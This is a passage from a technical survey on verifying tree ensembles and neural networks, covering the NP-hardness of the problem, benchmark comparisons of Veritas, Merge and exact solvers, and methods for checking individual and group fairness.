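Kantchelian and colleagues prove the result for tree ensembles by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here is an example with two clauses:

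- A or B or C
- not A or not B or C

The translation uses one tree per clause and one feature per variable, where a feature value above 0.5 means "true". Each tree tests the three variables in its clause. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. The leaf at the end of that path has the value −n, where n is the number of clauses, and all other leaves have the value 1.

In the example, the first tree gives −2 if A, B and C are all false, and the second gives −2 if A and B are true and C is false. If only A is true, both clauses are true and the sum is 2. If all three variables are false, the sum is −2 + 1 = −1. In general, the sum is n if every clause is true and at most −1 otherwise, because a false clause contributes −n and the other n − 1 trees add at most 1 each. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can exceed 0 would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

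Each of these trees has only four leaves, so the difficulty comes from combining them. For a single tree, Chen and colleagues can find the smallest input change that flips the decision, and the time this takes is proportional to the number of nodes.

For ReLU networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, translate the same puzzle. If the inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true, then 1 − x computes "not x". A clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

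1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause is true.

This translation has a gap, because a network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in a puzzle with no solution. Katz and colleagues try to exclude such inputs by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But at x = ½ the sum is 0, which is allowed. Requiring the sum to equal ε would work, since only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

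Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired both halves of the NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues. In the half showing that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had not ruled out that a counterexample might need numbers too long to write down and check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange avoid this problem by using a pattern of on and off ReLU units as the proposed solution. Once the pattern is fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. Verification therefore also takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units. Limiting the number of layers does not help, because the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

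### How many combinations are there?

An ensemble of M trees with L leaves each has up to L^M combinations of leaves. For 50 trees with 8 leaves each, this is 8^50, or about 1.4 × 10^45. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need more than 10^28 years to check them all. Devos and colleagues give L^M as the worst case for both Merge and Veritas.

The true number of output configurations can be much smaller if the model has few features. A tree with 8 leaves makes 7 comparisons, so 50 such trees have at most 350 thresholds. These thresholds cut the domain into a grid of boxes, and the grid is largest when the thresholds are spread evenly over the features:

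| Features | Thresholds per feature | Boxes in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 175 | 176² = 30,976 |
| 10 | 35 | 36^10 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 |
| 50 | 7 | 8^50 ≈ 1.4 × 10^45 |

A verifier could simply evaluate all 30,976 boxes of a model with two features. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification with d features takes time at most on the order of L^M or (2ML)^d, whichever is smaller, so it is polynomial if the number of features is fixed. Kumar's model of lateral spreading had only four features, which may partly explain why the solver needed less than a second per query.

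NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a model trained on real data may not be one of them. Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports that the time needed for exact verification grew exponentially with model size, ranging from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds across the datasets. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the training method may not be the cause. The models that were fastest to verify were also less robust.

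### A neighbourhood or the whole domain

Robustness queries avoid most of these combinations because they only concern inputs near one given input. Any leaf whose box lies outside this neighbourhood cannot be reached. Suppose 40 of the 50 trees have no threshold inside the neighbourhood, so each has a single reachable leaf, and the other ten have two reachable leaves each. Then at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations remain. For the refused 25-year-old in the loan model, changes of less than 5 left one reachable leaf per tree, so there was nothing to search.

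The advantage shrinks as the permitted change grows, because more thresholds fall inside the neighbourhood. It also shrinks as more features are allowed to change. In a picture of a digit, all 784 pixels can change at once, so even a small change to each pixel can make several leaves reachable in many trees.

A global property has no such neighbourhood. In a 2020 preprint, Devos and colleagues call finding the highest output over the whole domain the most difficult task in terms of the number of possible solutions. Comparing two inputs can be even harder, because there are up to L^(2M) pairs of leaf combinations before any constraint applies. A verifier that answers robustness queries in a second may therefore take far longer to check that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

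### Exact distances against quick ones

The preprint and the version that Devos and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021 share a title but have largely different experiments. The conference version measures the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, a slightly changed input that gets a different label. This distance is the largest difference between the two inputs in any one feature.

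Devos and colleagues compared Merge, Veritas and the exact mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues on seven datasets. They trained the models with XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting library, and solved the mixed-integer program with Gurobi. Merge and Veritas return a distance within which the decision provably cannot change. The table gives this distance as a percentage of the exact distance, and the average time per example.

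| Dataset | Examples | Exact, time | Merge, time | Merge, distance | Veritas, time | Veritas, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype (forest types) | 500 | 37.3 s | 2.88 s | 56.9% | 0.51 s | 99.2% |
| f-mnist (clothing) | 900 | 85.2 s | 0.25 s | 86.8% | 6.47 s | 90.8% |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 100 | 2,640 s | 2.87 s | 46.3% | 1.45 s | 88.1% |
| ijcnn1 (competition data) | 500 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s | 90.0% | 0.33 s | 99.5% |
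| mnist (digits) | 900 | 30.2 s | 4.26 s | 83.5% | 2.21 s | 85.5% |
| webspam (web pages) | 500 | 36.2 s | 1.17 s | 68.5% | 1.34 s | 94.7% |
| mnist2v6 (digits 2 and 6) | 500 | 0.66 s | 0.07 s | 91.7% | 1.60 s | 95.1% |

On the Higgs dataset, Veritas correctly proved decisions stable within distances that were, on average, 88.1% of the true ones. The exact method took 44 minutes per example, about 1,800 times as long as Veritas.

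Veritas proved larger distances than Merge on all seven datasets. It came within 5% of the exact distance on three of them. (The text of the paper counts four, but webspam misses by a fraction of a percentage point.)

The exact method took 114 hours in total, and Veritas took 2.7. Most of the difference comes from the 100 Higgs examples, which took the exact method about 73 hours. Without them, Veritas is still about 15 times faster. Merge's average times add up to 2.2 hours, so Veritas's advantages over Merge are its tighter bounds and more predictable running time. On covtype, the standard deviation of the time per example was 32 seconds for Merge and 0.07 seconds for Veritas.

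Merge's running time is also hard to control, because it can only stop between levels. For ten covtype examples, two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds. With four levels, Merge reached its memory limit of 8 GiB without producing a result. Veritas never used more than 150 MiB in these experiments.

The exact method was faster than Veritas on mnist2v6, although that model has 1,000 trees. It took 14 times as long per example on the ijcnn1 model, which has only 60 trees. Devos and colleagues could not explain why mnist2v6 was so easy. Ranking the two models by the worst-case count L^M would give the opposite order, so L^M is a poor guide to how difficult a particular model is.

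### Stopping the exact solver early

A solver for mixed-integer programs also maintains upper and lower bounds, so it could also be stopped early. Devos and colleagues recorded when the lower bound first reached 80% of the upper bound. Stopping there would have saved only 12 minutes of the 114 hours, because the solver's bounds usually stay loose until just before it finds the optimum. Veritas came within 20% of the exact distance in 82% of cases.

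These two figures measure slightly different things. A solver that reaches a 20% gap has proven that its answer is within 20% of the optimum. The 82% for Veritas could be calculated only because the exact solver had found the true distances. Without those, a Veritas user can judge how close a safe distance is to the true limit only from the counterexamples the search finds.

Dropping the requirement that variables be whole numbers does not solve the exact method's problems either. The relaxed program happened to give the exact maximum for the loan model, but Chen and colleagues found that its bounds were much weaker on real models. For models with ordinary training, its lower bound on the distance was less than a third of the exact distance on each of nine datasets. On Higgs, it took 50 minutes per example, compared with 68 for the exact program.

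Chen and colleagues also report that Merge reached 79% of the exact distance on Higgs, compared with 46.3% in Devos and colleagues' tests. The two teams used the same number and depth of trees, but Devos and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree contributes, so the models were different. The percentages therefore apply to particular models and could change considerably after retraining. The teams also used different processors.

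### The experiments in the preprint

In their 2020 preprint, Devos and colleagues compared Veritas only with Merge, and most of their queries were not about robustness. They generated 2,160 random queries for each of four datasets: insurance claims, Californian housing, forest types and Higgs. Each query was to find the model's highest output with certain features restricted to random ranges. These ranges left from 10% to nearly all of the leaves reachable, and the models had 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8. Each method had 30 seconds per query.

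Veritas gave a tighter upper bound than Merge on every query and found the exact maximum three to five times as often. These queries are closer to global properties than the robustness experiment is, so they are better evidence that Veritas can produce useful bounds over large parts of the domain. The evidence is still limited because the queries used random ranges, which may not resemble the constraints a lender or an engineer would set.

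For queries that neither method solved, the preprint compares the gaps between the upper and lower bounds. Veritas's gap was at most 50% of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three of the datasets, and in 69% of cases on Higgs. Merge's gap was that small in only 3% to 11% of cases.

But this comparison exaggerates the difference. Merge originally had no lower bound, so Devos and colleagues gave it one by adding up the lowest leaf value in each group of merged trees. That sum cannot be higher than the model's lowest output, so running the model on any single permitted input would have given a lower bound at least as good.

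The preprint also measures speed differently from the conference version, recording how long Veritas takes to match the best upper bound that Merge reaches, not how long either method takes to finish. Veritas was faster in 98% of the random queries (90% on Higgs) and more than a thousand times faster in 15% to 25% of them. These speed-ups are not comparable with those over the exact method in the conference version.

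### Questions about videos and football

The YouTube and football examples in earlier sections show that the same search can answer questions that Merge cannot. These questions involve constraints such as "add at most three words" and need concrete inputs as answers. In another YouTube example, adding "big" and "trailers" to "live", "breaking", "news" and "war" raised the predicted number of views 100-fold.

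Devos and colleagues asked when a backward pass in football raises the predicted chance of a goal within the next ten actions. Veritas generated a pass from near the goal line back towards the centre. Such passes often create danger because the goalkeeper has to move quickly.

The shots from near the corner flags are the most informative case because they exposed a probable fault in how annotators had labelled the data. The model's high predictions for these shots would probably have scored well on a test set labelled the same way.

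All of these cases are illustrations. Devos and colleagues do not compare the answers with those of any other method or measure how often such a search reveals a real fault. They also name fairness and legal requirements as reasons to verify models, and suggest varying only the protected attributes to look for people whom the model treats very differently, but they report no experiments on fairness or legal requirements. These experiments therefore leave open whether Veritas can answer fairness queries on realistic models within a useful time.

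### More than two classes

Tree verifiers usually handle a model with several classes by comparing two classes at a time. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that a naive use of this strategy can give incorrect results.

One way this can happen is that a third class overtakes both of the others. Suppose that a model originally assigns an input to class A, and that a small change produces these scores:

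| Class | Score after the change |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 5 |

Comparing only A and B suggests that the change can turn A into B, because B now scores higher than A, but the model predicts C. Pairwise comparison does work for checking whether the label can change at all, provided that the verifier compares A with every other class.

The preprint's digit experiment compares only the scores for 4 and 5, although a third digit could score higher than both. A picture where 4 outscores 5 may therefore not be a valid counterexample, because the network might not classify it as a 4. A distance within which 4 never outscores 5 is still safe, because the network cannot classify any picture within it as a 4.

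For the model to predict B, B must score higher than every other class, so the objective must be B's smallest lead over any other class. In the table, B leads A by 1 and C by −2, so the minimum is negative and the model does not predict B. The general formula in the original Veritas paper does not cover such a minimum. Devos, Cascioli and Davis generalise the verification task and propose an approximate search for it, which they say also handles other types of query.

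### One general engine or several specialised tools?

Veritas, the more general tool, also gave better robustness bounds than Merge, proving larger distances on every dataset. Merge was faster on three of the seven, because its early levels remove many impossible combinations without computing an estimate for each state. It may be the better choice when only a rough guarantee is needed quickly. Devos and colleagues left out two other tools, VoTE and Silva, because these check a fixed neighbourhood and do not estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

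A mixed-integer program is more flexible than Veritas in some ways, since it accepts conditions on the model's output and various definitions of distance. It gives exact answers, but its running time is hard to predict. Waiting an hour may be reasonable for a single important decision. For a training set of 100,000 examples, however, Devos and colleagues estimate that the mixed-integer program would need between 11 and 2,890 days. Veritas would need less than two days at the speed it reached on Higgs.

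Specialised tools have the greatest advantage where they use structure that a general search does not, such as the many features shared by the two people compared in a fairness check.

Another option is to train a model that is easy to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, extends earlier work on "large-spread" ensembles, in which the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are far apart. A verifier can check the robustness of such an ensemble in polynomial time.

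The loan model shows why this helps. Trees 2 and 3 both split at age 30, so a small change around that age can affect both trees, and their best leaves may conflict. If tree 3 split at 45 instead, no neighbourhood that lets age change by less than 7.5 years in either direction could contain both thresholds. If this holds for every feature and every pair of trees, any combination of reachable leaves is possible. The sum of each tree's best reachable leaf, the crudest of the bounds, is then the exact maximum, so no search is needed.

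This approach cannot help with a model already in use, because it restricts which trees training may build. The spacing also has to be chosen for a particular size of change. If the neighbourhood grows until it contains thresholds from several trees, the leaves can conflict again. A property of the whole domain involves all the thresholds.

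## Can individual fairness be checked over the whole input space?

Individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in protected attributes get the same decision. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain that only a pair of inputs can be a counterexample to a global property of this kind, and both can lie anywhere in the domain. Computer scientists call a claim that relates several runs of the same program a hyperproperty. A robustness check, by contrast, starts from one given input, which fixes the class that altered inputs should get, so a single wrong output is a violation.

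A model can pass a local fairness check around every training point and still violate fairness elsewhere in the input space. Khedr and Shoukry (2022) tested this in *CertiFair* on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In one setting, their verifier found no violation near any training point, but when they divided the whole input space into parts, only 65.98% of the parts were free of violations.

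Searching over pairs can be hard even when the model is very simple. Suppose a lender's model adds whole-number points for 40 yes-or-no features, adds one more point for applicants of 30 and over, and grants a loan from a fixed total upward. Finding the highest possible total is easy, because the best value of each feature does not depend on the others. But age changes the decision only if the other points add up to exactly one less than the required total. Deciding whether any combination of features does this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. (It becomes difficult when the point values are large numbers.)

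Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, study whether changing chosen features, such as protected attributes, can alter an ensemble's prediction. They prove that this question is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1, which make only a single comparison.

### Joining two copies of the model

The standard solution is to treat the pair as one input. Khedr and Shoukry place two copies of the network side by side, feed one person's data to each, and add a final layer that outputs the absolute difference between the two decisions, each of which is 0 or 1. A positive output means that the two people got different decisions. An ordinary verifier can then check the claim about pairs, because it is now a claim about single inputs to a larger network.

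The two people must also have the same unprotected features, but a condition such as equal income does not describe a box in the space of pairs. Khedr and Shoukry pass this condition to the verifier as extra constraints. Boetius and Leue build it into the network with two auxiliary networks. The first takes one person and outputs one version of that person for each value of the protected attribute. Each version goes through its own copy of the model. The second computes a number that is at least 0 exactly when all versions get the same class. The auxiliary networks need no training because a few hand-written layers express the conditions exactly.

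The verifier now searches a box again, and each shared feature appears only once, which can make the bounds much tighter. Suppose a score is 0.1 × income, plus 0.5 for applicants under 30, with incomes from 0 to 100. Bounding the two applicants separately gives 0.5 to 10.5 for the younger one and 0 to 10 for the older one, which shows only that the gap is at most 10.5. If the verifier writes both scores as functions of the same income, the income terms cancel and the gap is exactly 0.5. Veritas estimates its two outputs separately, so its early bounds don't account for the shared features.

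The same construction works for monotonicity. The first auxiliary network takes two arbitrary values of a feature and uses a minimum and a maximum to put the smaller one first. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, but they name α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it accepts networks with arbitrary connections.

### Fairify

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) tried the two-copy problem on 25 ReLU networks with 10 to 318 units. The networks predict whether a bank's client will open a term deposit (Bank Marketing), whether a borrower is a good credit risk (German Credit), or whether someone earns more than $50,000 (Adult). In the reported results, the protected attribute is age for Bank Marketing, sex for German Credit and race for Adult. When Biswas and Rajan gave the problem directly to the solver Z3, it settled one network within the limit of 30 hours per network.

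Their tool, Fairify, reduces the problem before calling the solver:

1. It cuts the range of any attribute wider than a chosen maximum size into smaller intervals. One interval from each attribute makes a part. A maximum size of 100 gives 510 parts for Bank Marketing and 201 for German Credit, and a maximum of 10 gives 16,000 for Adult.
2. In each part, it uses interval arithmetic to find units that are always off and removes them, which changes no output in that part. It also replaces units that are always on with plain weighted sums. The solver then checks the remaining units one at a time for any others that are always off.
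3. Z3 searches the reduced network for a violating pair, with a limit of 100 seconds per part.

The second step, removing units, matters most. Dividing the domain without it settled no more networks than the direct attempt. Fairify removed an average of between 11% and 96% of the units, depending on the network.

If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify also removes units that stayed off in 1,000 random trials and whose values suggest they rarely matter. This step can change the network's outputs, so a proof then applies only to the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest using in place of the original. In the main experiment, 48 of the 2,886 settled parts depended on this step.

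The results for the parts combine as follows:

- A violating pair in any part refutes the claim for the whole domain.
- A proof for one part covers only that part.
- The claim holds for the whole domain only if the solver proves every part.

The last rule assumes that both people in a pair always fall in the same part. They share their unprotected attributes, so this holds as long as Fairify does not divide the range of the protected attribute. If it divided age into decades, for example, the search would never compare a 25-year-old with a 45-year-old. The published algorithm makes an exception for unprotected attributes in which the two people may differ, but not for protected ones. In the main experiment, the maximum sizes were large enough that Fairify did not divide age, sex or race.

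Fairify found fairness violations in 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each. Biswas and Rajan then gave the other six an hour each, with smaller parts, and Fairify found violations in three more. That made 22 in total, with three undecided and none proved fair. Biswas and Rajan describe the first 19 as "verified", but in every case this means that Fairify found a violation.

The table shows five networks from the first run, under the labels that Biswas and Rajan gave them.

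| Network | Parts in the domain | Parts tried | Violated | Proven | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 (Bank Marketing) | 510 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 |
| GC3 (German Credit) | 201 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 |
| GC4 (German Credit) | 201 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 |
| AC9 (Adult) | 16,000 | 741 | 399 | 342 | 0 |
| AC11 (Adult) | 16,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

GC3 and GC4 get the same verdict, although Fairify found violations in 195 parts of GC3's input space and only two parts of GC4's. The results for each part are therefore more useful to a developer than the verdict, but they can also make a poor model look good. GC4 is right 70.67% of the time, and about 70% of the people in the dataset belong to one class, so it may seem fair only because it gives nearly everyone the same answer.

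Fairify was far from a complete proof for the Adult networks, because it never tried more than 5% of the parts it had divided the input space into. Refuting fairness is much easier, because one counterexample pair is enough. In one Adult network, Fairify took 21 seconds to find such a pair, two 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week and differed in only one attribute. Biswas and Rajan also ran queries that allowed a difference in one unprotected attribute, or covered only a target group such as people with certain degrees. Fairify proved no network fair on these queries either.

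Some networks can be proved fair over their whole input domain. Khedr and Shoukry trained networks with an added penalty for unequal treatment. Their verifier proved that one of these networks, which predicts reoffending from the Compas dataset, was fair in every part of the domain, compared with 47.22% of the parts after ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 68.30% to 65.08%. On the Adult dataset, the share of parts proved fair rose from 1.77% to 97.86%, and accuracy fell from 84.55% to 82.33%.

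### Sensitivity in tree ensembles

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* calls an ensemble sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that agree on all other features can get different labels. If the set contains the protected attributes, a sensitive ensemble violates individual fairness.

The paper proves that this question is NP-hard even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. The proof uses a construction by Kantchelian and colleagues that turns a 3-SAT formula into a tree ensemble whose sum is positive only if every clause is true. It adds a clause that is true only if a new variable Z is true, so the sum is negative whenever Z is false. Changing Z can then flip the label only if some choice of the other variables makes all the original clauses true, so a fast test for sensitivity to Z would also solve 3-SAT.

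To search for a sensitive pair, the paper translates the problem into pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between a constant and a weighted sum of 0–1 variables. The mixed-integer program for the loan model had variables p₄₀ and p₆₀ for "income under 40" and "income under 60", and q for "age under 30". For a fairness check, the two applicants can share the income variables but have separate age variables, q and q′. The constraints require the first applicant's sum to be at least 3 and the second's to be at most 2. One solution is p₄₀ = 0, p₆₀ = 1, q = 1 and q′ = 0, which gives sums of 4 and 1. It describes two applicants with an income of at least 40 but under 60, of whom only the younger gets a loan.

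Another version of the definition accounts for confidence. Many tree classifiers turn their raw sum s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this version, a pair counts only if one probability is at least 0.5 + p and the other is at most 0.5 − p, for a chosen p. In the paper's example, one pair has raw sums of −1.1 and 0.7, which give probabilities of about 25% and 67%. Another has sums of 10.1 and −9.9, which give probabilities close to 100% and 0%. With p = 0.2, only the second pair counts.

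The paper reports that its method is about ten times faster than existing tools on a set of gradient-boosted ensembles, and that users can give up some precision for more speed. Varshney and colleagues later returned to mixed-integer programs and reported results for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, including models with more than two classes. Both methods return single pairs. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the regions where such pairs occur.

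### Formulas for the fair regions

Fairify's parts follow a grid that has nothing to do with how the model makes decisions. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, instead derive short descriptions of the fair regions from the trees. For the loan model, with age as the protected attribute, the description would be "income under 40", since age changes the decision at every higher income. (The lender refuses everyone below 40, so this region is fair without being of much use to applicants.)

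Their method first computes a set of boxes that together contain every input where changing a protected attribute could change the prediction. It then looks for simple conditions that avoid all of these boxes. Suppose there are two boxes:

- x₁ above 1 and up to 5, with x₂ above 3 and up to 8
- x₁ above 4 and up to 7, with x₂ above 2 and up to 6

The conditions x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8 each avoid both boxes, so the method returns them as four separate formulas. The condition x₁ > 5 avoids only the first box and x₂ > 6 avoids only the second, so combining them gives a fifth formula, "x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6", that avoids both. Each round adds one more condition to the combinations that have failed so far. A user can stop after any round, and the formulas already found remain valid.

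Calzavara and colleagues prove that the method is sound, and complete in the sense that the finished list covers everything outside the boxes. But the boxes may be larger than necessary, in which case the formulas miss some fair regions.

The method was tested on random forests of up to 13 trees and a depth of up to 6, with sex as the protected attribute. For the largest forests, the table gives the share of inputs inside the boxes, where the method cannot rule out discrimination.

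| Dataset | Test set | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German Credit | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Health (ten-year mortality) | 2.0% | 25.9% |

For Adult and Health, ten formulas were enough to prove fairness for around 90% of the test set. For German Credit, twenty covered roughly 80% of the test inputs for which a proof was possible. However, these forests are small, and the number of candidate formulas can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

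### Similar people on either side of a boundary

So far, the two people have mostly had identical unprotected features. A lender may want a stricter rule, since it would also seem unfair if people with slightly different incomes got different decisions. Suppose applicants whose incomes differ by at most 1 (in thousands) must get the same decision, whatever their ages. The loan model breaks this rule, because a 25-year-old gets a loan with an income of 40 but not with 39.5.

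No model that uses income can satisfy the rule. Applicants with incomes of 0 and 1 must get the same decision, as must those with 1 and 2, and so on up to 100. Applicants who share all other features therefore get the same decision whatever their income. The same argument applies to strict global robustness, which only a constant classifier can satisfy if every feature is continuous. A fairness rule that compares only applicants with identical unprotected features avoids this problem, because a model that ignores age can still use income.

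Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that under the definitions used by CertiFair and Fairify, a network can pass only if its classification depends on categorical features alone. This criticism does not apply to Fairify's basic query, which requires identical unprotected features, but it does apply to queries that allow small differences in continuous features.

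When Khedr and Shoukry also allowed small differences in the numerical features, one of their Adult networks still passed the fairness check in every part of the domain. Each part fixes the categorical features, so if the numerical features can vary continuously, a network that passes must give everyone in a part the same class, regardless of age or working hours. This network was 82.34% accurate, compared with 84.55% after ordinary training. The strict rule reduced accuracy so little only because the categorical features were informative enough.

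Athavale and colleagues propose a weaker rule based on a classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. If the confidence at x is above a threshold κ, every input x′ similar to x must get the same class as x. Two similar inputs can therefore get different classes as long as neither has a confidence above κ. A continuous network can satisfy this rule and still use income if its confidence drops near the boundary between classes.

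Checking this rule requires reasoning about softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Athavale and colleagues approximate softmax with linear upper and lower bounds and add these to a version of the verifier Marabou that handles two copies of the network. The confidence generally depends on all the scores, but with only two classes it exceeds κ exactly when one score leads the other by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), about 2.2 for κ = 0.9.

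### Is the confidence threshold justified?

We can test the threshold on the loan model by applying the logistic function to the sum minus the cut-off of 2.

| Sum | Applicants | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 30 and over, income under 40 | refused | 99.3% |
| 0 | under 30, income under 40 | refused | 88.1% |
| 1 | 30 and over, income 40 to under 60; under 30, income 60 and over | refused | 73.1% |
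| 3 | 30 and over, income 60 and over | loan | 73.1% |
| 4 | under 30, income 40 to under 60 | loan | 88.1% |

Suppose κ = 0.9 and we compare applicants with the same income. Only those with a sum of −3 exceed the threshold, and the lender also refuses younger applicants with the same income. The model therefore passes, although age decides the outcome for every applicant with an income of 40 or more.

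The threshold also depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. If we divide every leaf value and the cut-off by ten, no confidence exceeds 62.2%, and the model passes at κ = 0.9 because the rule no longer applies to anyone. A developer could pass the check this way without making the model fairer, so the threshold means little unless the reported probabilities match how often the model is right.

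Athavale and colleagues partly avoid the arbitrary choice of κ by using binary search to find the lowest threshold at which the property holds. For the loan model with equal incomes, this threshold is 88.1%, so age can overturn a fairly confident decision. The sensitivity definition for trees is more lenient because both predictions must be confident. At p = 0.3, the applicants with sums of 4 and 1 would not count as a violation, since the refusal is too uncertain.

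When the strict rule is applied to people who are similar but not identical, it needs some exception near the decision boundary, because otherwise it rules out every useful model. No exception is needed for people who differ only in a protected attribute, because a model can satisfy the strict rule by ignoring that attribute. Adding a threshold in this case only makes the test easier to pass, and it exempts borderline applicants, for whom even a small effect of age or sex can change the decision.

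The exception is easier to defend if low confidence has consequences in practice. As an alternative, Boetius and Leue describe giving the network an extra output class for inputs where its answer is not robust. A lender could send applications in that class to a human reviewer. If the lender instead applies the model's decision automatically, the applicant gets no benefit from the model's uncertainty. Boetius and Leue also describe limiting how much the scores may change between similar inputs, which helps mainly when the scores themselves have consequences.

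### Proxies and causal effects

A model that never receives the protected attribute satisfies individual fairness automatically. Boetius and Leue call the property "overly simplistic" for this reason, and Khedr and Shoukry point out that other features can often predict the missing attribute. Suppose the loan model tested whether an applicant had held a bank account for less than ten years instead of whether they were under 30. Changing an applicant's age would have no effect, so a verifier would report that the model is fair, even though most younger applicants would get the same decisions as before.

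One reply is to let the proxy vary too. Devos and colleagues describe fairness queries in which the two people may differ in their protected attributes "or a proxy variable". For the modified loan model, the constraint would require equal incomes but allow different account histories, and the search would find the old violations again. Under the sensitivity definition for trees, the proxy is likewise added to the set of features that may change.

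However, somebody has to choose the proxies, and many features are related to age to some degree. A long account history may also be real evidence that an applicant repays debts, and treating it as a proxy prevents the model from using that evidence. As the list of proxies grows, fewer features can influence the decision, until only a constant model passes. Varying age and account history independently also produces impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old who has held an account for 30 years, but extra constraints can exclude them.

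The other reply is to use a causal model, a set of assumptions about how some features affect others. The model estimates what a person's other features would have been if the protected attribute had been different, rather than keeping them fixed. This idea is known as counterfactual fairness. An auxiliary network like those of Boetius and Leue could generate pairs of original and counterfactual inputs, if it can express the causal model.

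The choice of causal model can change which pairs count as violations. In the original loan model, a 25-year-old with an income of 50 gets a loan and a 45-year-old with the same income does not. Suppose each extra year of age raises income by 1. The right comparison is then a 45-year-old with an income of 70, who also gets a loan, so this pair is not a violation. But a 25-year-old with an income of 70, whom the lender refuses, now corresponds to a 45-year-old with an income of 90, who gets a loan, so the loan model still fails.

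A proof of fairness in this sense is only as reliable as the assumed effect of age on income, which no search over the trained model can confirm. Someone also has to decide whether age may influence the decision through income. The simpler check keeps income fixed, which implicitly allows that influence.

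## What if the property concerns shares of inputs or people?

On the loan model, a search for unfair pairs might return a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old, both with an income of 50, and only the younger gets a loan. This pair refutes individual fairness, but it doesn't show how much of the domain is affected. Age changes the decision at every income of 40 or more, which is 60% of the domain by area. If age mattered only for incomes between 40 and 41, the share would be 1%, and the search could still return the same maximum.

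Quantitative verification computes or bounds the share of the input domain that violates a property. This share depends on every region, whereas a search for a maximum can ignore regions that cannot contain the worst case. The verifier therefore has to weight each region and add up the weights. The weight can be the region's volume, which counts all possible inputs equally, or the share of actual applicants who fall in the region.

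### Acceptance rates depend on who applies

Group fairness requires a statistic, such as the acceptance rate, to be similar across groups. A common version, demographic parity, compares the two rates as a ratio:

P(loan | disadvantaged group) ÷ P(loan | advantaged group) ≥ γ,

where γ is often 0.8.

Suppose that 30% of applicants aged under 30 have an income from 40 to under 60, and that 40% of the others have an income of at least 60. The loan model then accepts 30% of the younger applicants and 40% of the older ones, a ratio of 0.75. If 40% of the younger applicants had an income from 40 to under 60, the two rates would be equal with no change to the model. A search over the trees alone therefore cannot establish group fairness.

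Equal acceptance rates would not make the loan model individually fair, since its decisions would still depend on age. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) makes this point about classifiers in general. Conversely, a model that ignores age can still have unequal rates. If it accepts everyone with an income of at least 60, and 20% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones have such an income, the ratio of acceptance rates is only 0.5.

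### Counting solutions is harder than finding one

NP problems are about whether a solution exists, and the corresponding problems of counting solutions form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). The logic puzzle from the section on hardness had two clauses, "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C". We can solve it by making C true, but to count its solutions we have to consider all eight combinations of true and false. Each clause rules out a different one, so there are six solutions.

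Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count also answers that question, and it can be much harder. If every clause has only two terms, a fast algorithm can find a solution whenever one exists, but counting the solutions is #P-complete, which means as hard as any problem in #P. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) cites a proof that computing the share of a neural network's domain that meets a condition is also #P-complete.

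The difference is also large in practice. Solvers that look for one solution to a logical formula routinely handle millions of variables, but Naik and colleagues note that programs that count solutions can handle only much smaller formulas.

### Adding up boxes

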